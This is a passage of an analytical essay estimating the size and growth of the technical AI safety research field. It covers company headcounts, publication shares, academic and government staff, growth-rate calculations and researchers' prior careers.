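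The companies say that 373 is too low, but this is not strong evidence, because a higher figure would make them look more responsible. They do know who works for them, however, and Olson agrees that the search was incomplete. The broad search criteria inflate the count of technical safety researchers, and the missing profiles lower it. The size of each error is unknown, so 373 is not a reliable upper or lower limit.

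Olson compares the 373 with total staff to argue that the companies invest little in safety. The comparison depends on whom else they employ. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in March 2026, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. A company with 1,000 employees might have 400 researchers, 40 of whom work on safety. Safety researchers would then be 4% of all staff and 10% of researchers. If the company hired 1,000 salespeople, safety researchers would fall to 2% of all staff but remain 10% of researchers, so the balance between safety and capabilities research would not have changed.

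IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies a little under 2,000 employees in September 2025. The company presumably had between 2,000 and 5,300 employees in March 2026, so 119 people would be roughly 2% to 6% of its workforce. Steady growth would put the March workforce at about 3,200 and the share at 3.7%, close to the figure for all four companies together.

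Two of Olson's other examples suggest that staff numbers are a poor guide to what a team achieves. She notes that about a dozen people at DeepMind, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research that led to a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Olson uses these cases to show that companies win more praise for such projects than their staffing justifies. But the cases also show that a low headcount alone doesn't prove that a company neglects safety.

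Headcounts leave out computing power as well. In 2023 OpenAI announced a new team and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year. If it had kept the promise, the researchers would have had far more resources than one would guess from their number.

### Putting the 373 into McAleese's total

Since McAleese's company figures look low, it is tempting to replace them with the newer count:

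604 − 85 + 373 = 892

The total rises by 48% to 892, and the companies' share of the field rises from 14% to 42%. But 892 is not a better estimate of the field, because it is based on a broad definition for four companies and a narrower one for everybody else. McAleese counted dedicated technical teams, while Glass.ai also included people who secure products or protect users' mental health.

Using the broad definition consistently would mean applying it to the remaining 519 FTEs too. That would add security and user-safety staff at other AI companies, along with many university researchers who study how systems fail, and bring the total well above 892. Using the narrow definition would mean removing the people among the 373 who don't do technical safety research. The total would then probably fall below 892, though Glass.ai may have missed many researchers who do fit the narrow definition.

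The two sources also differ in that McAleese estimated working time in September 2025, whereas Glass.ai counted people in March 2026. The 373 include staff at xAI, while the 85 cover only the other three companies.

The difference in dates may matter for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. If its workforce grew from just under 2,000 to about 3,200 in those six months, and its safety staff grew at the same rate, McAleese's 40 would have become about 66. Growth would then explain about a third of the gap between 40 and 119. The rest would have to come from the broader definition or from researchers McAleese missed.

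The correct adjustment depends on how many of the 373 do technical safety research as McAleese defines it. Nobody has published that share, but the arithmetic shows how much it matters:

| Share of the 373 who do technical safety research | People at the four companies | Total for the field |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 85 | 604 |
| 50% | 187 | 706 |
| 75% | 280 | 799 |
| 100% | 373 | 892 |

If 23% of the people Glass.ai counted work on technical safety, the new count agrees with McAleese's old one. A share between a quarter and three-quarters seems plausible because Glass.ai included many kinds of work. That would put the field's total between about 610 and 800, plus any researchers Glass.ai missed. Uncertainty about four companies could therefore change the total by about 200 people.

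Another option is to leave the companies out. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* saw a case for including every frontier AI company's safety team or none. Removing Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI leaves 519 FTEs, and removing Meta would lower the figure slightly more. This figure is better for tracking change over time, because most of it comes from organisations whose staff outsiders have some chance of counting. But it can't serve as a total, because it omits some of the largest and best-funded teams in the field.

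### Publications as a substitute for staff numbers

These companies publish some of their research, and the share that concerns safety might indicate how much effort goes into safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure that share using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 posts from Anthropic's blog (2021 to 2025), and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023.

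Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety items changed over time. Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to stand out because it has the strongest reputation for safety. He concluded that someone who judged only by current output might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

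Such a conclusion rests on little data. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying two posts in a typical year would change that year's share by about 33 percentage points. A title may also be a poor guide to a paper's purpose. Finke himself thought the biggest fault was counting every item equally, since a short blog post and a paper by 30 people represent very different amounts of work. He also noted that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

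Readers of a forum copy of Finke's analysis raised more serious objections. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. This makes Anthropic's share too low, and could also create a false decline if its researchers moved more of their posts to that site over the years. Finke accepted the point and said he would need to make a second version. He had already suggested that the share might instead have declined because Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more, while the balance of research stayed the same.

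Another reader objected that companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret, because competitors could use it, but are freer to publish safety work. Finke replied that he expected successful capabilities results to appear after about six months. The reader answered that the leading companies rarely share anything that would improve their best models. If the reader is right, publications overstate the safety share at all three companies.

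The same reader noted that Google DeepMind does much more scientific research outside language models than the other two companies, and can publish it without helping its rivals. Because these papers aren't about safety, they make the safety share of its publications look low compared with the others.

A hypothetical example shows how large these effects can be. Two companies each run 100 language-model projects, ten of them on safety. Each publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others, so safety makes up 10% of its language-model projects but 40% of its language-model papers. The second company also publishes 40 papers on biology and physics. This lowers safety's share of its papers to eight out of 60, or 13%, although it does as much safety work on language models as the first.

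To turn even a reliable publication share into a headcount, someone would have to multiply it by the number of researchers at the company, which is also uncertain, and assume that safety and capabilities researchers publish at the same rate. Finke suggested using preprints, early versions of papers posted online, and weighting each by its number of authors. This would measure people's effort more closely, but it would still leave out everyone whose work the company keeps secret.

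## Researchers in universities and government institutes

McAleese's 2025 table includes about 15 university research groups with 130 FTEs between them, or 22% of his total of 604. Universities are much more open about their staff than the large AI companies, and most groups list names on a web page. Knowing which groups to look up is harder. Someone counting researchers from a list of AI safety organisations will probably miss a professor who studies why language models give false answers but calls the subject natural language processing.

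### Work under another name

The researcher who corrected CHAI's row raised this objection in the same comment on McAleese's post. He suggested that McAleese call the total "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". That number includes some employees who don't work on safety and leaves out everyone who works on safety elsewhere. He expected the second error to be much larger than the first. He could vouch for this in academia and guessed that it was true of other sectors.

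McAleese agreed, and mentioned researchers who split their week between safety and other language-model work. The CHAI researcher replied that he also meant people who work almost entirely on safety but don't describe their work that way. A count of full-time safety researchers can reasonably omit the part-timers but should include these people. McAleese said he might add a category for such omissions, but has not done so.

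McAleese's estimates for CHAI (two for 2022 and one for 2025) and the researcher's correction range from 10 to 30. Some people have presumably left since 2022, but such a wide range for a well-known centre with a public staff page suggests that his figures for the other university groups are rough too. If they were all too low by the same proportion as CHAI's (10 instead of 18), the total would be 234 FTEs instead of 130. One correction is weak evidence for that, since readers are more likely to comment on a figure they know is wrong.

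The CHAI researcher recommended looking for the missing Chinese groups among the country's research institutes, and linked to one in Beijing. He thought some American "responsible AI" programmes, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University, might also belong, depending on the definition. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as possible and asked for the names of any he had missed.

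McAleese's technical table now has one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. Publication data suggest that the table undercounts researchers in China. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, tracks research around the world. In its *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024, 12% of articles had an author at a Chinese institution, compared with 21% for the United States. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced more of these articles than any other institution except Carnegie Mellon, but neither is in the table.

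If Chinese groups made up 12% of the field and the rest of the table were right, they would have about 80 FTEs. This estimate is rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the project defines AI safety very broadly and that its trained classifier includes some irrelevant articles. The data also omit work published only in Chinese, so they understate China's share.

### Estimating the academic share

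In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech proposed a way to count academics without finding them one by one. He started with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then multiplied it by the share of their work that might help to control very advanced systems. He left out the best-known university safety centres because he had already counted them with the safety organisations.

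Leech built the relevant share from four smaller guesses:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims at capabilities, and S is the share that aims at short-term safety, such as making current systems reliable. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. Robustness research is an example, since a system that breaks on slightly noisy input is both unsafe and not very useful. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

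With invented values of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.45% + 0.2% = 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 people. Raising SL to 20% doubles the answer to 1,170. Raising only CS, from 5% to 10%, gives 990, about 400 more people, and few people could say with any confidence which of those two percentages of capabilities research helps with safety. Leech warned readers not to trust the averages his model produced.

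80,000 Hours adapted this method for the widest of its three 2022 estimates, the one that ran from 125 to 1,848 technical FTEs. The width is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a counter finds 100 FTEs at safety organisations and adds a share of 90,000 academics:

| Share of academic work judged relevant | Academic FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 190 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 550 |
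| 1% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 1,900 |

In this example, the total is 125 if 0.03% of academic AI research is relevant, and 1,848 if 1.9% is. The range therefore covers views from almost no research being relevant to one project in 60. The number of academics affects the total far less. If 1% of the research is relevant, the total is 840 people using Leech's lowest figure and 1,030 using his highest. 80,000 Hours was also unsure about the organisations and added academics outside computer science, so its own shares won't match these exactly.

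Leech wanted to know how much academics contribute, so he also assumed that a unit of their work was worth 80% less than a unit of work aimed directly at the long-term problem. With that discount, the 585 people in the first example count as 117. A headcount should leave the discount out because the discounted figure measures contribution rather than the number of people.

Commenters on Leech's post mostly argued about the discount. One thought that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the work when weighted by value, which would require a discount well above 80%. He thought the core problems need people deliberately trying to solve them. He noted that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, and then two from safety researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech answered that the nine were just examples he had come across. Another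 commenter thought that a researcher who had never considered extreme risks might do 10% less useful work on a relevant topic, or 98% less.

Another objection to using such a count to judge neglectedness came from Benjamin Todd, who pointed out that most problems benefit from research done for other reasons, so the academics lower AI safety's priority only if it benefits more from such research than other problems do. Another reader observed that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed because thousands of zoologists study animals. I agree that zoologists shouldn't count as welfare researchers, but the comparison fits interpretability less well, because an academic and a safety organisation may run nearly the same experiment.

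### Counting papers and their authors

Publication counts can be used to estimate the share of academics who work on AI safety. ETO's classifier found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. If 2% of Leech's 90,000 academics work on safety, that is 1,800 people. This estimate assumes that safety papers take as much work as other papers, and it uses ETO's very broad definition of AI safety.

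Other researchers have looked only at major conferences, where much of the best-known AI research appears. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the search found 91% of the safety papers but also wrongly flagged 41% of the others. They therefore had a Gemini model read the 11,831 papers that matched a term, and it kept 6,442. They checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with more than 90%.

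The 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as "pure safety" if it matched only safety terms, and classed authors in the same way from all their papers together:

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

The 9,634 pure safety authors outnumber McAleese's 604 FTEs by 16 to 1, but most are probably not full-time safety researchers. About 87% have only one paper in the collection, including students who moved on to other topics and co-authors who ran one experiment or supplied a dataset. The total also covers almost six years, so it includes both people who left research in 2021 and people who started in 2025.

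Limiting the count to the 1,233 authors with two or more papers removes many occasional contributors, but also some committed researchers. The count excludes mixed authors, meaning those with even one ethics term, such as "misinformation" or "copyright", in any of their papers. People who write more papers are more likely to be classed as mixed: 51% of authors with two or more papers are, compared with 9% of those with one. Including the mixed group raises the number of repeat authors to 3,561, but some of them mainly study ethics. None of these figures includes safety researchers who publish only on blogs or inside a company.

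The definition matters here as much as it does for organisations. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. They counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, but put general robustness and explainability in a separate class, so their definition was narrower than Roytburg and Miller's. They found 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1% of the collection, slightly more than the 2.8% that Roytburg and Miller classed as pure safety. The two shares are hard to compare because Roytburg and Miller didn't have the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences and put some safety papers in the mixed group.

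Even Silva and Oduro's narrower class includes much research that 80,000 Hours might not have counted. Interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and alignment training make up 72% of it. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. An interpretability paper may help prevent a catastrophe, but its authors may simply be curious about how neural networks work.

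A third analysis, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), gives the most direct support to the CHAI researcher's objection. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three large machine learning conferences, and found 2,328 on safety. It then checked authors' affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of safety organisations, training fellowships and funders. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with a full text available, only 150 had a connection to anything on the list. A count based on such a list would probably miss the people who wrote the other 84%.

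Most papers on safety, broadly defined, at these conferences come from outside the recognised organisations. Scaling McAleese's total up in the same proportion, by multiplying 604 by 954/150, gives about 3,800 FTEs, which is almost certainly too many for his definition. Many of the outside authors spend only part of their time on safety. The dedicated organisations publish a lot of their work outside these conferences, so the 150 papers understate their effort. The search also missed perhaps 10% of affiliations.

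Working time per paper would be a better basis for estimating full-time equivalents (FTEs) than the number of authors. The same analysis found 744 safety papers at the three conferences in 2025. If each paper took one person-year across all its authors, the total would be 744 FTEs. At half a person-year per paper it would be 372, and at two it would be 1,488. Nobody seems to have measured how much working time the papers took, and the calculation leaves out work on papers that the conferences rejected.

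Some collections of papers can't be used to test the undercounting objection. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) noted that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. They assembled 1,780 safety papers by extending an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. This was reasonable for their purpose of comparing safety with ethics, but a headcount based on those papers would favour well-known groups, as McAleese's list does.

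### Government institutes

Governments employ fewer safety researchers than universities do, but theirs are easier to count. McAleese put the UK AI Security Institute at 50 technical FTEs, more than any other organisation in his table. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. Its parent department gives the same figure in its annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026).

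McAleese's figure of 50 may have been too low in September 2025, or the AI Security Institute may have grown since. Official figures can also be out of date. Another page from the institute, which carried news from February 2026, still listed "over 30 technical staff", less than a third of the number in the annual report.

"Technical staff" also covers more people than technical safety researchers. A July 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute describes a security engineering team that builds secure computing platforms for the institute's researchers, which many definitions would treat as support. The institute also studies how AI might influence people's views and how society could become more resilient, subjects that McAleese's 2022 rules would mostly have excluded. Counting all 100 staff would raise his 2025 total by 50, or 8%, while counting only half of them would match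 his original figure.

His technical table lists no safety institute outside Britain. He put the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with 10 FTEs, and the European AI Office, with 50, in his non-technical table, although the American centre also tests models. In its advertisement, the British institute describes itself as the world's largest team devoted to understanding the risks of advanced AI. If so, each of the others probably has fewer technical researchers.

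Governments also fund researchers they don't employ. In February 2026 the British institute announced funding for 60 alignment projects. If each had one full-time researcher, that would be 60 FTEs, more than McAleese counted at the institute itself. Many of these researchers would work at universities, and existing counts might already include them in their research groups or might have missed them.

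## How fast the number has grown

McAleese counted 277 FTEs in technical AI safety in 2022 and 604 in 2025, so by his figures the field slightly more than doubled in three years. An annual growth rate makes it possible to compare periods of different lengths:

annual growth rate = (end ÷ start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

The doubling time is how long a number takes to double if it keeps growing at the same rate g:

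doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 21% a year, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.191, or about 3.6 years.

### Six growth rates from one author

McAleese published a growth rate with each count, and his totals imply several more.

| Basis | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Curve he fitted in 2022 | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Curve he fitted in 2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Rounded totals, 300 to 600 | 26% | 3.0 years |
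| 277 to 620, his first 2025 total | 31% | 2.6 years |
| 277 to 604, his corrected total | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 197 to 604, leaving out "Other" in 2022 | 45% | 1.9 years |

Rounding lowers the rate because it raises the 2022 figure by 23 and lowers the 2025 figure by four. The 45% leaves out the "Other" row, which the 2025 table lacks. But the 2025 table also lists many more organisations, partly because McAleese searched harder, so some of the apparent growth may be people who already worked in the field but had not been counted.

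Errors in the 2022 count also have a large effect on the estimated growth rate. If the errors in its rows are unrelated, a plausible range for that count is 205 to 375, which means growth to 604 was between 17% and 43% a year. McAleese's own wider range of 99 to 558 gives growth of between 3% and 83% a year. Both calculations ignore the uncertainty in the 604 figure.

### Filling in the missing years

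The two fitted curves are weaker evidence than they look, because each runs through a long series of points that are not yearly observations. For each curve, McAleese had one estimate of every organisation's current size and the year it started, and he used a rule to fill in the years between.

The rule in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* was straight-line growth from zero at founding, and in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* it was a constant size. An organisation that started in 2015 and has 10 staff in 2025 shows the difference:

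| Year | Straight-line rule | Constant-size rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 10 |
| 2017 | 2 | 10 |
| 2020 | 5 | 10 |
| 2023 | 8 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 |

This organisation doubles between 2020 and 2025 under the straight-line rule, which is 15% a year, but stays the same size under the constant-size rule. With the constant-size rule, the field's total rises only when a new organisation opens, and all of that organisation's later hiring is counted in its first year. This makes the early totals too high, which lowers the fitted growth rate.

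Applying both rules to the 2025 table shows how much lower. In this calculation, groups that closed reach their listed size in the year they closed.

| Year | Straight-line total | Constant-size total |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | 50 |
| 2015 | 22 | 56 |
| 2016 | 26 | 108 |
| 2020 | 70 | 154 |
| 2022 | 132 | 386 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

An exponential curve fitted to the logarithms of the constant-size totals for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year, the same as McAleese's result. The same fit to the straight-line totals gives 31%, or about 30% if each organisation starts with one person instead of none. Both fits use the same organisations, founding years and present sizes, so the difference of about ten percentage points comes only from the choice between constant-size and straight-line totals. The fall from 28% in 2022 to 21% in 2025 is therefore not evidence that growth slowed.

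The straight-line rule also has faults. McAleese noted that it would be inaccurate for an organisation that grows quickly and then levels off. It can also overstate recent growth, because it counts a group that opened in 2024 as having no staff that year. McAleese's 2022 count of 197 FTEs at named organisations provides a rough check. It is well above the straight-line figure of 132 and about half the constant-size figure of 386. The 2022 list was incomplete, so the right number was probably higher than 197, and neither figure seems close to it.

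The constant-size rule also distorts the estimates for the most recent years. The estimated total grows by 50% a year from 2020 to 2023, then reaches 605 in 2024 and 604 in 2025. A reader thought the curve was starting to look S-shaped, with growth slowing. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data left out organisations that would open later in the year. That partly explains the flat total, but the rule also prevents existing organisations from adding anyone in 2025. The total could change only through new groups, which added 24 FTEs, and closed groups, which removed 25.

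Both rules miss organisations that opened and closed before McAleese made his list, so early totals are too low and growth looks faster than it was. The 2025 table includes only three closures. It omits Encultured AI, which had two FTEs in the 2022 table.

### The figure for 2015

The 2025 graph shows about 50 FTEs in 2015. A commenter named Daniel, who remembered the field at that time, objected to this figure. He would have guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he considered research on existential risk from AI, and he asked whom McAleese was counting. McAleese agreed that the figure was too high and attributed the error to the constant-size rule. Google DeepMind has 30 FTEs in the table and opened in 2010, so under this rule it is counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 on, which equals Daniel's maximum for the whole field in 2015.

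The straight-line rule gives 22 FTEs for 2015, or 25 if organisations start with one person, and both figures fit his memory. One person's recollection ten years later is weak evidence, but there is very little other evidence from outside the table for the early years.

The growth rate depends considerably on the starting figure. Growth from 56 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 27% a year. Starting from 30 makes it 35%, and a figure below 30 would make it higher still. Part of that increase would reflect a change in definition, because the 2025 table includes work on misuse and AI security that Daniel may not have had in mind.

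### Do the totals always turn out too low?

McAleese's figure for 2016 rose from under 50 in his first post to over 100 in his second. One commenter took such revisions as a sign that the true number for 2025 is 50 to 100% higher than his total.

The argument assumes that past figures rose because of newly discovered people, and that the present list is missing as many. Applying each rule to each list tests the first assumption for 2016:

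| Rule | 2016 total from the 2022 list | 2016 total from the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25 | 26 |
| Constant size | 110 | 108 |

Applying the same rule to both lists produces almost the same result. The increase that prompted the argument came almost entirely from switching rules rather than from the longer list.

For 2022 the commenter has a better case. The two tables can be compared row by row, treating Vincent Conitzer's group as the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that he directs:

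| Change in FTEs at named groups | Effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in 2022 | | 197 |
| Net growth at 17 groups active on both lists | +56 | 253 |
| Four groups that closed, left technical work or have no 2025 row | −30 | 223 |
| 20 groups or individuals active by 2022 but not on that year's technical list | +143 | 366 |
| 29 groups that have started since | +238 | 604 |

The 20 additions include Stanford's Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs), David Bau's interpretability group (12) and Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin (10). All 20 additions together account for 35% of the apparent growth in three years. If they had been their present size in 2022, McAleese should have counted 340 FTEs at named groups that year, 73% more than he did. If they had been half that size, he should have counted about 269, or 36% more than he did.

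Some of the 143 were not really overlooked. Epoch AI was on his non-technical list in 2022, and "Other" included MATS fellows. Constellation's 18 FTEs may not be researchers. So the 2022 list probably missed a good deal of the field, but an undercount of 50 to 100% is near or above the most this comparison supports.

The 2025 list may not miss the same share. When he compiled it, McAleese had data from MATS and better search tools, so he probably missed fewer organisations. But the comparison can reveal only groups that he eventually found, so university researchers who never describe their work as AI safety could be missing from both lists.

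A constant undercount wouldn't affect the growth rate. If McAleese found 60% of researchers both times, the true numbers would be 67% higher than his counts in both years and would have grown just as fast. But if he found a larger share the second time, his counts would overstate growth. For example, if he found 60% in 2022 and 80% in 2025, true growth of 20% a year would look like 32%.

Correcting the 2022 baseline for the 20 additions lowers the growth rate from 45% a year to between 21% (from 340 to 604 people) and 31% (from 269 to 604). Around 30% is a reasonable central estimate for named organisations, though 20% or 40% would not be surprising. At 30%, the number doubles in a little under three years. The straight-line fit gives a similar rate, but this adds limited support because both calculations use the same 2025 guesses for the size of each organisation.

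Most of the increase has come from new organisations. The 17 groups active on both lists grew by only 10% a year combined, and the average group had about nine FTEs in both 2022 and 2025. The combined growth also includes some doubtful changes. Apart Research went from 4 to 30 FTEs, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from 25 to 10, a figure that is probably too low.

### How the 2022 forecast did

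McAleese also extended his 2022 curve to predict 484 FTEs for 2025, 20% fewer than the 604 he later counted. That seems respectable for a forecast three years ahead, especially since he was unsure of the 2022 number when he made it.

Part of the error came from the starting point. A curve that grows 28% a year and reaches 484 in 2025 passes through about 231 in 2022, but McAleese's own count that year was 277. He fitted the curve to a shorter table of 18 rows. Had he started from 277 with the same growth rate, he would have predicted 581, within 4% of his later count.

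But 604 is a poor test of the forecast because it comes from a broader list than the one the curve was fitted to. Without the 143 FTEs at groups that existed when the earlier list was made but weren't on it, the count is 461 and the forecast is 5% too high. The forecast also included people who posted on the Alignment Forum, most of whom the 2025 count leaves out. Adding 80 people for them, as in 2022, raises the count to 541, and the forecast is then 11% too low. The forecast was roughly right, but since reasonable adjustments change whether it was too high or too low, the comparison can't show whether the field grew faster or slower than 28% a year.

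His forecast for the number of organisations was clearly too low. He expected it to grow 14% a year and reach 40 by 2029, which implies about 24 in 2025. The 2025 table lists 66 active organisations, or 46 without the 20 that existed by 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the forecast.

The 2022 post predicted 1,000 technical researchers by 2028, though its conclusion gives the date as 2030. Growing from 604 to 1,000 by September 2028 would require 18% a year, less than any rate in the table of McAleese's estimates. At 21% a year the field would reach 1,000 in spring 2028, and at 30% in summer 2027. If the commenter who suspects a large undercount is right, the field may have had 1,000 researchers before the end of 2025.

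Forecasts of this kind can also be mistaken for new data. In March 2024 a forum user, Vaipan, asked whether anyone had recalculated the familiar figure of 400 people, since many more safety organisations now existed. McAleese answered by applying his 28% annual growth rate to the 400, which covered both technical and policy work. Over a year and a half, that gives about 580. This 2024 estimate rests only on the 2022 count and an assumed growth rate. McAleese suspected that the number in academia had grown faster than the number at new organisations.

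### Growth in capabilities staff

A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the field was growing more slowly than research to make AI more capable. The commenter estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for safety. The commenter's evidence was that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers doubled roughly every two years.

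Tripling in four years means growth of 32% a year, and doubling every two years means 41%, so both fit the estimate. OpenAI's tenfold increase means growth of 78% a year, about twice the commenter's figure.

More recent staff numbers show even faster growth. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and that OpenAI had reached 770. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Indian Express in *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. IBTimes UK gives figures for Anthropic from the company's own filing.

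| Company | Start | End | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 770, late 2023 | 4,500, March 2026 | about 115% |
| OpenAI, planned | 4,500, March 2026 | 8,000, end of 2026 | about 110% |
| Anthropic | 940, end of 2024 | 5,300, September 2026 | about 170% |

These rates are approximate. Epoch AI, which collects such figures, warns that companies' staff numbers appear sporadically and may be months old when reported. If OpenAI's figure of 770 was three months out of date, for example, its growth rate to March 2026 would fall to about 100%, still far above 40%.

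The larger problem is that most of these employees are not capabilities researchers. Epoch AI found that recent growth in job openings was especially concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings in March 2026. The company added about 3,300 people in the year to September 2026, and if 12% of them were researchers, it gained about 400. That would be growth of 67% if it started the year with 600 researchers, or 40% if it started with 1,000. The commenter's range would therefore be right only if at least half of Anthropic's roughly 2,000 employees in September 2025 were researchers. That is possible if one counts enough engineers as researchers, but a rate above 40% seems more likely.

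OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing unusually fast. Google DeepMind was already much larger than Anthropic, and its headcount is hard to compare with either company's because, as Epoch AI points out, many people who support its work may be employed elsewhere in Google. Universities can't grow anywhere near 100% a year. Growth of 30 to 40% a year may be about right for capabilities research as a whole, even if it is too low for the companies that train the most capable models.

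Conference papers have the advantage that they can be counted each year. At three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the number of accepted safety papers grew from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, or about 150% a year. The number of accepted papers on other subjects grew by 32% a year over the same period. By this measure, safety research grew far faster than the rest of the field, contrary to what the commenter suggested.

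The number of safety researchers didn't necessarily grow by 150% a year, because once chatbots were in wide use, many academics could turn to jailbreaks or model interpretability without changing jobs. Most of the growth in papers also came from outside the organisations that McAleese counts. Still, the number of papers connected to recognised safety organisations or funders grew from five in 2019 to 150 in 2026, or more than 60% a year, even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

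Anthropic's safety staff appear to have grown more slowly than the company as a whole. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 15 safety FTEs in 2022, shortly before the company had 85 employees, and 40 in September 2025, when it had just under 2,000. On average, the safety estimate rose by 39% a year, while total staff more than tripled each year. If Glass.ai's count of 119 people in March 2026 is used as the endpoint instead, safety staff grew by about 80% a year, still well below the growth in total staff. Much of the difference is presumably due to hiring for sales and other commercial work.

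For the field as a whole, the commenter's comparison depends heavily on which of McAleese's growth rates one uses. If capabilities staff grow by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers halves in a little over six years. If safety staff grow by 30%, halving takes about 18 years. The constant-size rule biases the 21% estimate downward, so the gap in growth rates is probably smaller than the commenter thought.

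## What these researchers did before

If the number of technical AI safety researchers grows by about 30% a year, more than half of today's researchers joined within the past three years. Some came straight from university, and others left jobs in another field. There is no known breakdown of previous careers for the whole field. The available evidence comes from a few surveys and the figures that training fellowships publish about the people they admit. It gives a rough idea of how many newcomers were students and a much vaguer idea of how many were software engineers, but it doesn't include the share who had worked in machine learning, the branch of computing behind nearly all current AI systems.

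### One career, five labels

The same person's prior career can be labeled differently depending on the rule used. For example, someone who spent five years on a physics doctorate, two years as a software engineer and six months in a training fellowship before taking a research job at a safety nonprofit could be labeled a physicist or a software engineer.

| Rule | Her label |
|---|---|
| Last job before any safety work | software engineer |
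| Last position before her current post | AI safety fellow |
| Longest position | academic researcher |
| Highest degree | doctorate in physics |
| Route of entry | training fellowship |

All five labels are accurate, and they are useful to different people. A recruiter deciding where to advertise probably cares most about the researcher's last job before safety work, while a university planning its courses would care more about her degree. People make mistakes when they compare a share based on jobs with a share based on degrees.

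The first two rules differ only in when they count her as entering the field. The first uses her fellowship, so it records her as coming from software engineering, while the second uses her first research job, so it records her as coming from AI safety and leaves out her software background. The second rule becomes less informative as more people enter through fellowships.

Machine learning experience is hard to classify because it overlaps with the other categories. A doctoral student in machine learning is also an academic, and a software engineer may have spent two years training models. If a survey makes these people choose one of "academia", "software engineering" and "machine learning", they have to leave out part of what they did.

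The same problem occurs with real people. ARENA is a London training programme that spends about five weeks teaching machine learning skills for safety research. Twenty-six people completed its eighth round in May and June 2026. One was listed as a software engineer and eight as doctoral students, based on their occupation when they joined. But four of the 26 had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year, and 12 held a doctorate or were studying for one. At least three of those four engineers and four of those 12 were therefore listed under other headings.

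Software engineers were 4% of participants in the ARENA round by occupation but 15% by experience. Some of those counted only by experience are probably among the eight people listed under "AI safety work or fellowships", which ARENA says includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another programme. In the previous round, in January and February 2026, ARENA counted seven software engineers among 29 participants (24%) by either measure. Their share therefore fell by 20 percentage points by occupation and by nine by experience.

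### Asking people in the field

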